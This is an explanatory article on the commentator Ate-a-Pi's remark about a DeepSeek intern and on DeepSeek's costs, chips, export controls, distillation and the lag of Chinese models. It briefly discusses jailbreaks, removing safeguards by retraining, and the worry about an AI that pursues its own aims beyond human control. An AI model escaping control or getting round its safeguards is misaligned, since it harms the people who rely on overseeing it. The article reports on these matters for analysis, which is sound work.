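# Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) on DeepSeek, Chinese AI labs and US–China competition

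## Who is Ate-a-Pi, and what did the account report about DeepSeek?

Ate-a-Pi is the display name of @8teAPi, an X (formerly Twitter) account that comments on new AI models, the companies that make them and their funding. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab whose models set off a sharp fall in American technology shares in January 2025. Only one of the account's statements about DeepSeek can be traced to a reliable quotation. That statement, a single sentence about a former intern, became minor evidence in an argument over whether DeepSeek had any plan for making powerful AI safe.

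Prakash Narayanan runs the account and uses that name in public. (The writer who quoted the DeepSeek remark spelled the first name "Prakesh".) AI:AM, the website of a live morning show about AI, lists Narayanan as co-host and links to the X account. According to the biography there, Narayanan took a degree in electrical engineering at Stanford, worked in investment banking and distressed debt (the debts of companies in trouble) in Asia, and then worked on credit scoring with machine learning before large language models existed. The biography also claims 55,000 followers and more than 300 million impressions. The page is partly a pitch to sponsors, so those figures may be inflated, but the career matches what Narayanan has said on air. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, a live show of 11 February 2026, Narayanan mentioned keeping journals at Stanford from 1999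 to 2003 and having been "a professional financier".

The biography suggests expertise in finance and in building things with AI, but doesn't mention work at an AI lab or research on safety. The oldest post the site highlights is a February 2025 comparison of the Grok 3 model with Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports. Neither the site nor the show's episode notes describe what the account was known for before 2025.

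Narayanan's co-host is Nathan Labenz, who runs the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Labenz focuses more on research and risk, while Narayanan focuses more on deployment and "the economic upside". On the February show, Narayanan described a home-made stock tracker built with Anthropic's Claude and forecast that AI would be capable of a junior software developer's tasks in 2025 and a senior lab researcher's by 2027, with companies taking another two or three years to put each step to use. After the previous month, Narayanan leaned toward expecting all of it sooner.

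By June 2026 the pair were broadcasting on most weekday mornings, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026), from a studio that Narayanan had "vibe-coded", meaning that he described the software to an AI, which wrote it. That week's guests discussed machine consciousness, Europe's position in AI and the financing of data centres. In the first half of the February broadcast, also on The Cognitive Revolution, Narayanan questioned the economist Samuel Hammond about Chinese competition. The claims about DeepSeek in the second half are those of another guest, Jeremie Harris, not Ate-a-Pi's.

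### DeepSeek and the panic of January 2025

Narayanan said on that show that friends at hedge funds mostly don't believe in AI and see it as something like crypto. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, is an exception. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI releases, describes DeepSeek as the fund's AI lab. High-Flyer trades with mathematical models and already had a large stock of chips for that purpose. The AI entrepreneur Han Xiao called DeepSeek the fund's side project for getting more use out of them.

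DeepSeek was publicly known before 2025. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, had written about its research papers in May 2024. The lab later released two better models within a month of each other.

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), a component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. The computation per token is therefore closer to that of a much smaller model, although the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

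R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek started with the base version of V3 and had it attempt the same problems many times, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Training reinforced the correct attempts, and the model learned to write longer chains of reasoning, check its work and backtrack when an approach failed. OpenAI had shown that this kind of training worked with its o1 model in September 2024, but DeepSeek let users see the full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden.

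Both V3 and R1 are open-weight models. DeepSeek published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models, modify them or sell access to them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add a filter or switch the model off. DeepSeek can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines, and it can't take those copies back. Most of the safety argument about DeepSeek is based on this lack of control.

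The public discovered DeepSeek through its app, which was released on 11 January. The app was free and had no advertising, and part of its appeal was that users could watch the model reason. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought that seeing the reasoning made people trust the answers more. When the app entered the top ten of the US App Store, the investor Olivia Moore put its downloads at about 300,000 a day worldwide, roughly as many as Claude had received in the whole previous month. The app reached first place over the weekend of 25 and 26 January.

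On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about 17% of its market value. Sellers reasoned, roughly, that a little-known Chinese lab had matched the best American models, apparently for under six million dollars, so the world might need far fewer expensive chips than investors had assumed.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered a reasonable counterargument, the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed, about coal, that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use more of it in total. By this argument, cheap models create demand for chips to run them. Which side is right depends on whether there is a limit to what people want from AI. Efficiency will reduce demand for chips if there are few useful tasks and current models can already do most of them, but it will increase demand if better models keep opening up new uses,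 because each dollar spent on chips buys more.

The timing suggests that investors were slow to react. R1 had been public for a week, and the low training cost figure for a month, in the technical report on V3. The new fact that weekend was the app's place in the charts. Narayanan made the complaint more generally in February 2026, saying that Twitter ran "a month or two ahead of the market". The DeepSeek case fits, at least for V3, but it is only one case, and people who follow AI on X also often predict things that never happen.

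### The "AI doomer" reply

DeepSeek's staff had said they wanted to make open-source AGI "a reality for everyone". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. While the market was still reacting, Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked on X whether DeepSeek had any safety researchers.

Ate-a-Pi answered that it had spoken to a former DeepSeek intern and "had to explain the concept of 'AI doomer'". "AI doomer" is slang for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. The term is often dismissive, and many of the people it describes dislike it.

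Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted the exchange in his account of the panic. He gave no date for the reply, but it must be from late January 2025 or earlier. Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone. Just before quoting the exchange, he asked how DeepSeek expected building AGI and giving it to the whole world to end well, and answered that it had no idea: "The plan is Yolo." He put McAleer's question and Ate-a-Pi's reply directly below this, then discussed the other people who had replied to McAleer, many of them abusively, and who held that open release was itself the safety plan.

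The exchange seems not to have harmed relations. Mowshowitz was a returning guest when The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* aired live on 24 April 2026, with Narayanan co-hosting.

The first difficulty in interpreting the reply is its ambiguous grammar. Ate-a-Pi wrote that they had spoken to someone "who interned there and had to explain" the concept. This most naturally means that Ate-a-Pi explained the term to an intern who had never encountered it, but it could also mean that the intern explained it to colleagues at DeepSeek. The second reading would be more damning, because it would mean several people at the lab were unfamiliar with the idea. Mowshowitz did not say which reading he had in mind.

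On either reading, the report is second-hand, and its witness is unnamed, with no team or dates given. The V3 technical report lists around 140 technical authors, so an intern who spent a summer on data processing could easily miss a colleague working on safety. Ate-a-Pi did not claim to have asked about one, and the reply to McAleer's question about staff was about vocabulary.

It is also English-language vocabulary, from an argument mostly among Americans on X. A Chinese engineer could train models to refuse requests for bomb recipes without ever coming across the word "doomer". Still, the remark is some evidence that people at DeepSeek didn't often discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. In early 2025, an intern at OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly have heard people argue about it. If it had been a common topic at DeepSeek, an intern there would probably have picked up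 the idea, even under another name.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of interns at a Chinese lab where nobody discusses extinction would need the term explained, and that 50% would still need it explained at a lab where people do, because of the language. Someone who began at even odds between the two kinds of lab should then move to about 62% for the first. That is a small shift in their view of the lab's culture, and the same remark should barely change their view of whether DeepSeek tests its models before release.

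Narayanan's own leanings make the story slightly more credible. A safety campaigner would have had a motive to make DeepSeek look reckless, and an employee of a rival lab would have had a stronger one, but Narayanan was neither, as far as the public biography shows. The more likely distortion is that the conversation was trimmed to make it funny, which is common on X.

Mowshowitz bases his argument on DeepSeek's publicly stated aim of building AGI and giving it away, and on its release of the weights of its best models, so the argument doesn't depend on the intern. Those facts will be enough for someone who thinks that irrevocably releasing a system smarter than people would be a catastrophe. But neither they nor an anecdote about slang will persuade someone who thinks that wide access is the best protection against a few companies or governments controlling such a system.

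### What DeepSeek has done about safety

In December 2024, a few weeks before the exchange, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-backed research institute, organised the commitments through an industry alliance. The signatories promised, among other things, to set up internal structures for managing safety and to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming).

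When McAleer asked his question, DeepSeek had already given a formal answer of sorts, though a weak one. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can sign such a document without its research staff, let alone its interns, hearing about it, so the anecdote can be true even though DeepSeek signed the pledge.

Better evidence came in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 with a safety evaluation in the supplementary material. DeepSeek had used standard tests to check the model for harmful and biased answers and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when an external filter screened the conversation. The paper acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give dangerous instructions, that its reasoning ability made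 those instructions more workable, and that outsiders could remove the protections through further training.

That is real safety work, and it is evidence against the claim that DeepSeek did none. But the evaluation appeared eight months after the weights, and it doesn't show how much testing came before the release. According to *Nature*'s news report, the team added detail on safety after the journal's reviewers commented on the draft. The better score also depends on the filter, which is part of DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads R1 and runs it themselves gets the model without it.

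The tests dealt with misuse, where a person asks for something harmful and the model supplies it. Doomers worry mainly about a system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can stop. Narayanan drew a similar distinction on the February 2026 show, asking Harris whether a probability he had given was for doom or for losing control of a superintelligence. A lab could do well on every test in the *Nature* supplement and still have nothing to say about losing control of an AI system. The natural reading is that the intern had not heard of this second concern.

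DeepSeek launched V4, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 24 April 2026, according to a West Virginia University research newsletter (WVU, 2026). In July it released a smaller model, V4-Flash-0731, which it said had "substantially enhanced agentic capabilities", meaning that it is better at carrying out long tasks by itself. Willison noted that the file is 167 gigabytes and available for download. Mowshowitz's objection of January 2025 applies more strongly to this release than to R1, because a model that can act for hours unattended can do more damage if someone misuses it or if nobody is controlling it.

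## Did DeepSeek train its models for under six million dollars?

The loudest argument that week in January 2025 was over whether DeepSeek had really matched the best American models for under six million dollars. The figure is almost certainly true for the final training run, but it is too low by a factor of at least ten, and probably much more, for everything DeepSeek had to spend to be able to make such a model. No dated post by Ate-a-Pi about DeepSeek's training costs, efficiency or stock of chips has turned up, so it is unclear whether the account took a side.

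### Where the figure comes from

DeepSeek published the number in its technical report on V3. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour), and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 US export rules. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the training amounts to about 57 days on the whole cluster.

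Nearly all of that time went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The table also includes R1, whose costs DeepSeek published later.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
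| R1, trial version (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, released version | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained on its own cluster. Two dollars an hour was a fair market price, though Zvi Mowshowitz thought it slightly high. But an H100 sold for around $25,000 at the time, so 2,048 chips at that price would cost about $51 million, not including servers, cables or electricity.

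DeepSeek also said in the report that the figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. These include ablations, in which researchers remove one component and retrain to see how much it mattered. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified about DeepSeek to the House science committee, estimated that there were hundreds of such experiments.

The $5.576 million figure covers only the rental price of the chips for the final run, which produced the released model. The total cost would also include buying the chips, paying the staff, collecting the data, and all the experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek correctly labelled the figure as the cost of the final run, but other people treated it as the total.

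### How V3 saved compute

*The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses a standard rule of thumb to estimate the arithmetic in a training run, multiplying the parameters active on each token by the number of tokens, then by six. The six covers two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters on every token, it would have needed 18 times as many operations, and at the same speed pre-training would have cost nearly $100 million.

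That saving explains the comparison that most impressed people in December 2024. Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that models this good were supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 chips. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, about 11 times as many as V3's 37 billion. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the mixture-of-experts design is enough to account for almost the whole gap, without any secret method or chips.

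The experts sit on different chips, though, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another, and the H800's weakness is its slow links. DeepSeek's engineers limited this traffic by sending each token to eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, on no more than four machines, and they scheduled the transfers to happen while the chips were calculating. They also had to stop the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts, since the chips holding those experts would delay all the others. They did this by slightly raising the scores of underused experts after each training step. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes the low cost to designing the model and the hardware set-up together.

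V3 also does most of its large multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number needs and lets an H800 do up to twice as many of these multiplications per second. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. To limit the rounding error, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In its tests, the model's error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit version. American labs were already doing something similar, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

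These figures allow a rough check on DeepSeek's honesty. Dividing the operations by the reported pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is around a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its top speed in 8-bit, which is unremarkable for a large run. The weights are public, so anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders have to take the number of tokens on trust. Even if DeepSeek trained on twice as much text as it reported, the final run would have cost about $11 million, which would have caused much the same panic.

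### R1's $294,000

As of January 2025, DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1, so reporters applied V3's figure to it. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI's o1 had reportedly cost.

DeepSeek published R1's actual training cost, $294,000, in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. Reuters' *China’s DeepSeek shook the tech world* (2025) led with the figure. DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, again priced at $2 each. As The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* explained, this leaves out the much larger cost of V3. The $294,000 covers only turning V3's base version, which could already write, program and do a fair amount of mathematics, into a reasoning model. Adding V3's cost gives $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" happened to be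 right for R1 as a final-run cost.

The disclosure counts against a suspicion raised by Patel and colleagues, who had noticed that the original R1 paper gave no figure for compute. They argued that DeepSeek withheld it to avoid revealing that it had more chips than it admitted. By DeepSeek's numbers, R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3, well within the capacity of the cluster DeepSeek had already described. DeepSeek could still have used undisclosed chips for experiments, which the $294,000 also leaves out. It did acknowledge using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for preparatory work on a smaller model.

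### What people made of the number in January 2025

Compared like for like, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a leading American model, not a thousand times cheaper. Many people nevertheless concluded that frontier AI had become cheap. The journalist Kevin Roose joked that American companies were bragging about how much they spent while DeepSeek had got there "with $47 and a refurbished Chromebook". The serious version of this view mistakenly compares the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with American companies' entire budgets. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, although Anthropic was raising billions.

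Some of that difference was also due to timing. V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, which was seven months old by then. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, the cost of matching GPT-4o would have fallen by more than half in those seven months for any competent lab.

Others thought the number was a lie. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC on 23 January that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. Samuel Hammond, whom Narayanan questioned on air a year later, also said DeepSeek had trained on H100s. Neal Khosla, who runs the health-technology company Curai, called DeepSeek a Chinese state operation to make American AI unprofitable. None of the three offered evidence.

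Wang's claim wouldn't refute DeepSeek's figure even if it were true. A lab with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them and use the rest for experiments and for serving customers, and every large lab owns far more chips than it uses for any one run. To refute the figure, someone would have to show that the V3 run itself was bigger than DeepSeek reported, and the arithmetic above makes that unlikely.

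The 50,000 figure probably comes from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who posted in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, but also the H800 and the much weaker H20, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China at the time. "Hopper" seems to have become "H100" as people repeated the figure.

The best-supported view at the time was that the figure was true but people were misreading it. Dean Ball called it DeepSeek's marginal cost, which excluded the cluster and the staff. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had made the point weeks before the panic in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Mowshowitz accepted, pending better evidence, that the run had cost $5.5 million on H800s, but put the full cost orders of magnitude higher.

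Outsiders could only guess at DeepSeek's total costs, partly from the number of names on the V3 report. Lambert estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost $500 million, perhaps over $1 billion. Nabeel Qureshi, who writes about technology, put the chips alone at more than $1 billion and the staff at $50 million a year or more. Lambert had said only that the staff could easily cost more than $10 million.

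### The SemiAnalysis estimate

Patel and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, four days after the market fell. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but said these were not all H100s. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and the remaining 30,000 or so were presumably mostly H20s. DeepSeek shared all of these chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

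The estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's commercial model of the chip market and its authors' judgement, not on invoices, customs records or a named source at DeepSeek. The authors were sure that hardware spending exceeded $500 million, but were less definite about the $1.6 billion, which they gave as the result of their analysis. NSDPI (2025), a national security institute at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases unsubstantiated.

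Public sources document fewer chips. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a *Financial Times* report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. Adding the 2,048 H800s brings the documented total to about 12,000. This is a minimum, since companies don't have to disclose their hardware. Even so, these chips would have cost well over a hundred million dollars at ordinary prices, so DeepSeek's operation cost far more than six million dollars even if the SemiAnalysis estimate is set aside.

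### What has come out since

A transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in July. In it Liang puts the company's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American labs have. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, which published the text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warned that software had transcribed the recording and might have got numbers wrong. Bloomberg's reporters had not verified the transcript either (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026). However, an investor in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 that the contents were genuine (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026).

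If the number is right, Wang was almost certainly wrong. A company with 50,000 H100s in January 2025 would not have had only 20,000 chips' worth of computing power sixteen months later unless it had lost or sold most of them. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 mixed chips is closer to Liang's figure. An H20 does only about a seventh of the arithmetic of an H100, so the mix amounts to roughly 24,000 H100s. This is weaker support than it looks, because DeepSeek may have bought chips in between, Liang may not have counted High-Flyer's, and a founder asking for money has a reason to sound short of hardware.

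Press reports on DeepSeek's finances give a better idea of the total cost. DeepSeek lost 935 million yuan in 2025, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The American outlet The Information put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan, about ten times the figure for all of 2025. Both figures come from The Information's unnamed sources. They imply that revenue in 2025 was around 47 million yuan and costs were around 980 million, or about $137 million. Costs for that one year were therefore nearly 25 times the famous figure, but well below Lambert's guess.

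It is also hard to reconcile with $1.6 billion of servers. A company that spread that sum over five years would record $320 million a year for the servers alone, more than twice DeepSeek's entire costs in 2025. The reported figures don't show whether much of the hardware was on High-Flyer's books, which is quite possible given how much the two companies share, or SemiAnalysis's estimate was too high.

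DeepSeek has since spent heavily on computing. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the company spent about 1.2 billion yuan renting and buying AI hardware in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. The 2026 figure is roughly what SemiAnalysis thought all of DeepSeek's servers had cost by January 2025.

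## What did DeepSeek show about export controls and the US–China race?

No dated post by Ate-a-Pi has been found about chip controls, other Chinese labs or who would lead the race, so there is no forecast from the account to check. Other people began arguing within days of the panic about whether DeepSeek had shown that the controls were useless or that America needed them.

Export controls did not stop a Chinese lab from building a strong model. They probably slowed China down, though Chinese labs have stayed within months of the best American models that the public can use.

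### How the H800 got through

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China by keeping the H100's calculating speed and cutting its link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. For much of 2023, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as the restricted H100. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the rules.

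DeepSeek bought the chips legally, but IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 probably violated a separate restriction on using American chips in large supercomputers. If so, the export controls failed partly because that restriction wasn't enforced.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculates far more slowly than an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster. A model has to read its parameters from memory again for each token it generates, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. Reasoning models generate many tokens, both in training and in use. The 2023 rules therefore left China with a chip that was poor for pre-training but rather good for the kind of reasoning R1 made popular.

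### The case that the controls failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared two days after Nvidia's shares fell. It argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to get more out of the chips they have. It also argued that broad controls cost American companies sales and do little for America's lead.

This argument starts from solid evidence. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, the arithmetic of the run is consistent with that, and anyone can test the model. The claim that scarcity caused the efficiency is an inference, and it is only partly supported. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to cope with the H800's slow links, and they would have needed to do less of this work with H100s.

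But V3's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design. That design makes the chips exchange more data, so slow links are a reason to avoid it. Google had published such models by 2021, before the controls existed. A lab short of chips has a strong motive to use the design, but so does any lab that pays for its own computing.

For the controls to have sped China up, the efficiency gained because of the shortage must also more than make up for the lost chips, and nobody has measured either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls left DeepSeek with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have had, and that the shortage made its training twice as efficient. DeepSeek would then get two-fifths as much out of its hardware as it would have without the controls.

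DeepSeek also published its efficiency methods, so American labs could apply them to their own far larger clusters. This weakens the idea that chip scarcity gave China a lasting advantage, even if scarcity did lead to those methods.

Some people who wanted looser export controls had money at stake. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called for lifting controls on chips for inference (running a finished model rather than training one) and acknowledged a conflict of interest. That doesn't make him wrong, but inference and training had become harder to separate, since R1's training consisted largely of running the model.

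### The reply

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued that it was shortsighted to call the controls futile. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued for smarter controls rather than none. CSIS attributed DeepSeek's success partly to gaps in the earlier rules and argued that controls could still matter if the US dealt with smuggling and with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

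Much of the reply is that export controls take time to work. A chip bought in 2023 still works in 2025, so a ban does little until a company's old stock becomes too small or too slow compared with what rivals are buying. On this view, V3 could only be a test of the 2022 rules, which had a loophole, and not of the 2023 rules. The dates support this, but they don't show that the later rules would work. A defender of controls who always appeals to delay can never be proved wrong, so there has to be a date by which the effect should appear.

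IFP gives other examples of leaks. Huawei stockpiled chip components, including high-bandwidth memory, before restrictions on them took effect. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Chinese AI efforts, in some cases against US rules.

The reply also depends on the claim that DeepSeek would have made a better model with more compute. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, explained that a better algorithm gets more performance from the same compute, but adding compute still improves performance further. In *On DeepSeek’s r1*, Mowshowitz called DeepSeek "strongly compute limited" and saw no clear reason why more compute would not have given a stronger model.

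How much stronger is harder to say. Teortaxes, an X commentator who follows DeepSeek closely, thought that with enough compute the lab could match o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, within a month, but Mowshowitz didn't think that was safe to assume. DeepSeek may also face a shortage that export controls don't affect. Teortaxes wrote that its next model might need, as well as more chips, a thousand more engineers to build varied problems for it to practise on.

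The best evidence for the reply comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In an interview that reached English readers in November 2024, he said that the bans on shipping advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He was speaking to a Chinese publication before DeepSeek was famous, so he was probably not trying to influence Washington. In the leaked transcript of May 2026, he again said the company was short of hardware, though by then he was talking to investors.

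A smaller piece of evidence is that DeepSeek's service slowed badly when R1 became popular with the public in January 2025. A chip shortage could explain this, but most small companies would have the same problem if their app became famous so suddenly.

### V4 and the turn to Huawei

DeepSeek V4 should have been a cleaner test of the export controls, because by April 2026 the H800 had been off the legal market for two and a half years. A frontier model trained entirely on Huawei chips would be good evidence that the controls no longer worked, while one trained on old or smuggled Nvidia chips would suggest that China still had no substitute.

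It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. ServerNews' *Китайская DeepSeek скрытно занимается разработкой собственного ИИ-ускорителя для инференса* (2026), relaying a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia and Huawei chips to train and run its models and was developing its own inference chip to reduce that dependence.

Meanwhile, China could still get some Nvidia chips. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 but let sales resume that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is better than the H100. Chinese companies could also smuggle chips or rent them abroad. China has not been under strict controls, so V4 doesn't show what a Chinese lab can do under them.

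DeepSeek seems to be preparing for a future without Nvidia. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), which drew on a Taiwanese news site, the company is ordering 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The estimated cost is $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip, which is near the bottom of the $15,000 to $25,000 range the site gives for an H20. If each Ascend did half the work of an H100, the order would add computing power equal to about 80,000 H100s, four times what Liang said DeepSeek had in May.

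Huawei may not be able to fill all its orders, though. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company can't make enough AI chips for its home market. Critics can fairly say that the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. But the shortage is also what we would expect if the controls on chipmaking equipment were working, since those limit how many advanced chips Chinese factories can produce. Both effects may well be real, with the shortage mattering more now and the added customers mattering more in ten years.

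### Distillation

Distillation also gives Chinese labs some of the benefit of American compute without the chips. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The American lab has already paid for the expensive part, finding out how to produce good answers.

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. According to the summary of Anthropic's report in Gwern Branwen's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, the labs held more than 16 million conversations with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the conversations to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 (around 1%) to DeepSeek.

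Even 150,000 answers can be useful. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes turning smaller Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and another researcher got good results with 17,000. But 16 million conversations would be a tiny pre-training dataset. At a thousand tokens each, they come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of V3's pre-training data. A lab can use distillation to teach a capable model new habits and skills with little compute, but it still needs the compute to make that model.

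Anthropic's accusation also comes too late to explain the events of January 2025. OpenAI said at the time that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. DeepSeek later told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training text came from the web and so included some AI-written material. Neither company has published enough to establish whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

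Distillation gives Chinese labs a way around the chip export controls, so the controls achieve less than they would without it. But it also means that the small gap between Chinese and American models makes Chinese labs look more capable than they would be on their own. A lab that learns from a released model also tends to stay behind it, at least in the skills it copies.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

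The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available American model, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the release of its weights and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The index puts models from different years on a common scale.

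| Model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

OpenAI released its preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1's release. So on this index R1 matched the preview rather than the finished o1, which fits Mowshowitz's judgement at the time that R1 was slightly weaker than o1. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had concluded that China had "roughly caught up" and that any strategy relying on a lasting American lead was fragile. Mowshowitz disagreed that China had roughly caught up but agreed that such a strategy was fragile, and that still looks right.

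Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a month had passed without a better open model appearing. It scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The lag of open models is somewhat higher on other measures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimated the lag at 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 but only 2.2 for the larger version of V4, the smallest gap it recorded.

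These figures may make the open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, or the questions can leak into its training text. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks after R1's release, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released.

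A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

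Benchmarks also don't measure whether people find a model useful. SemiAnalysis judged in August 2026 that R1 had been little used for economically valuable work, while newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3 could do real programming work. By that standard, the Chinese labs were further behind in January 2025 than people assumed during the panic, and have made more progress since.

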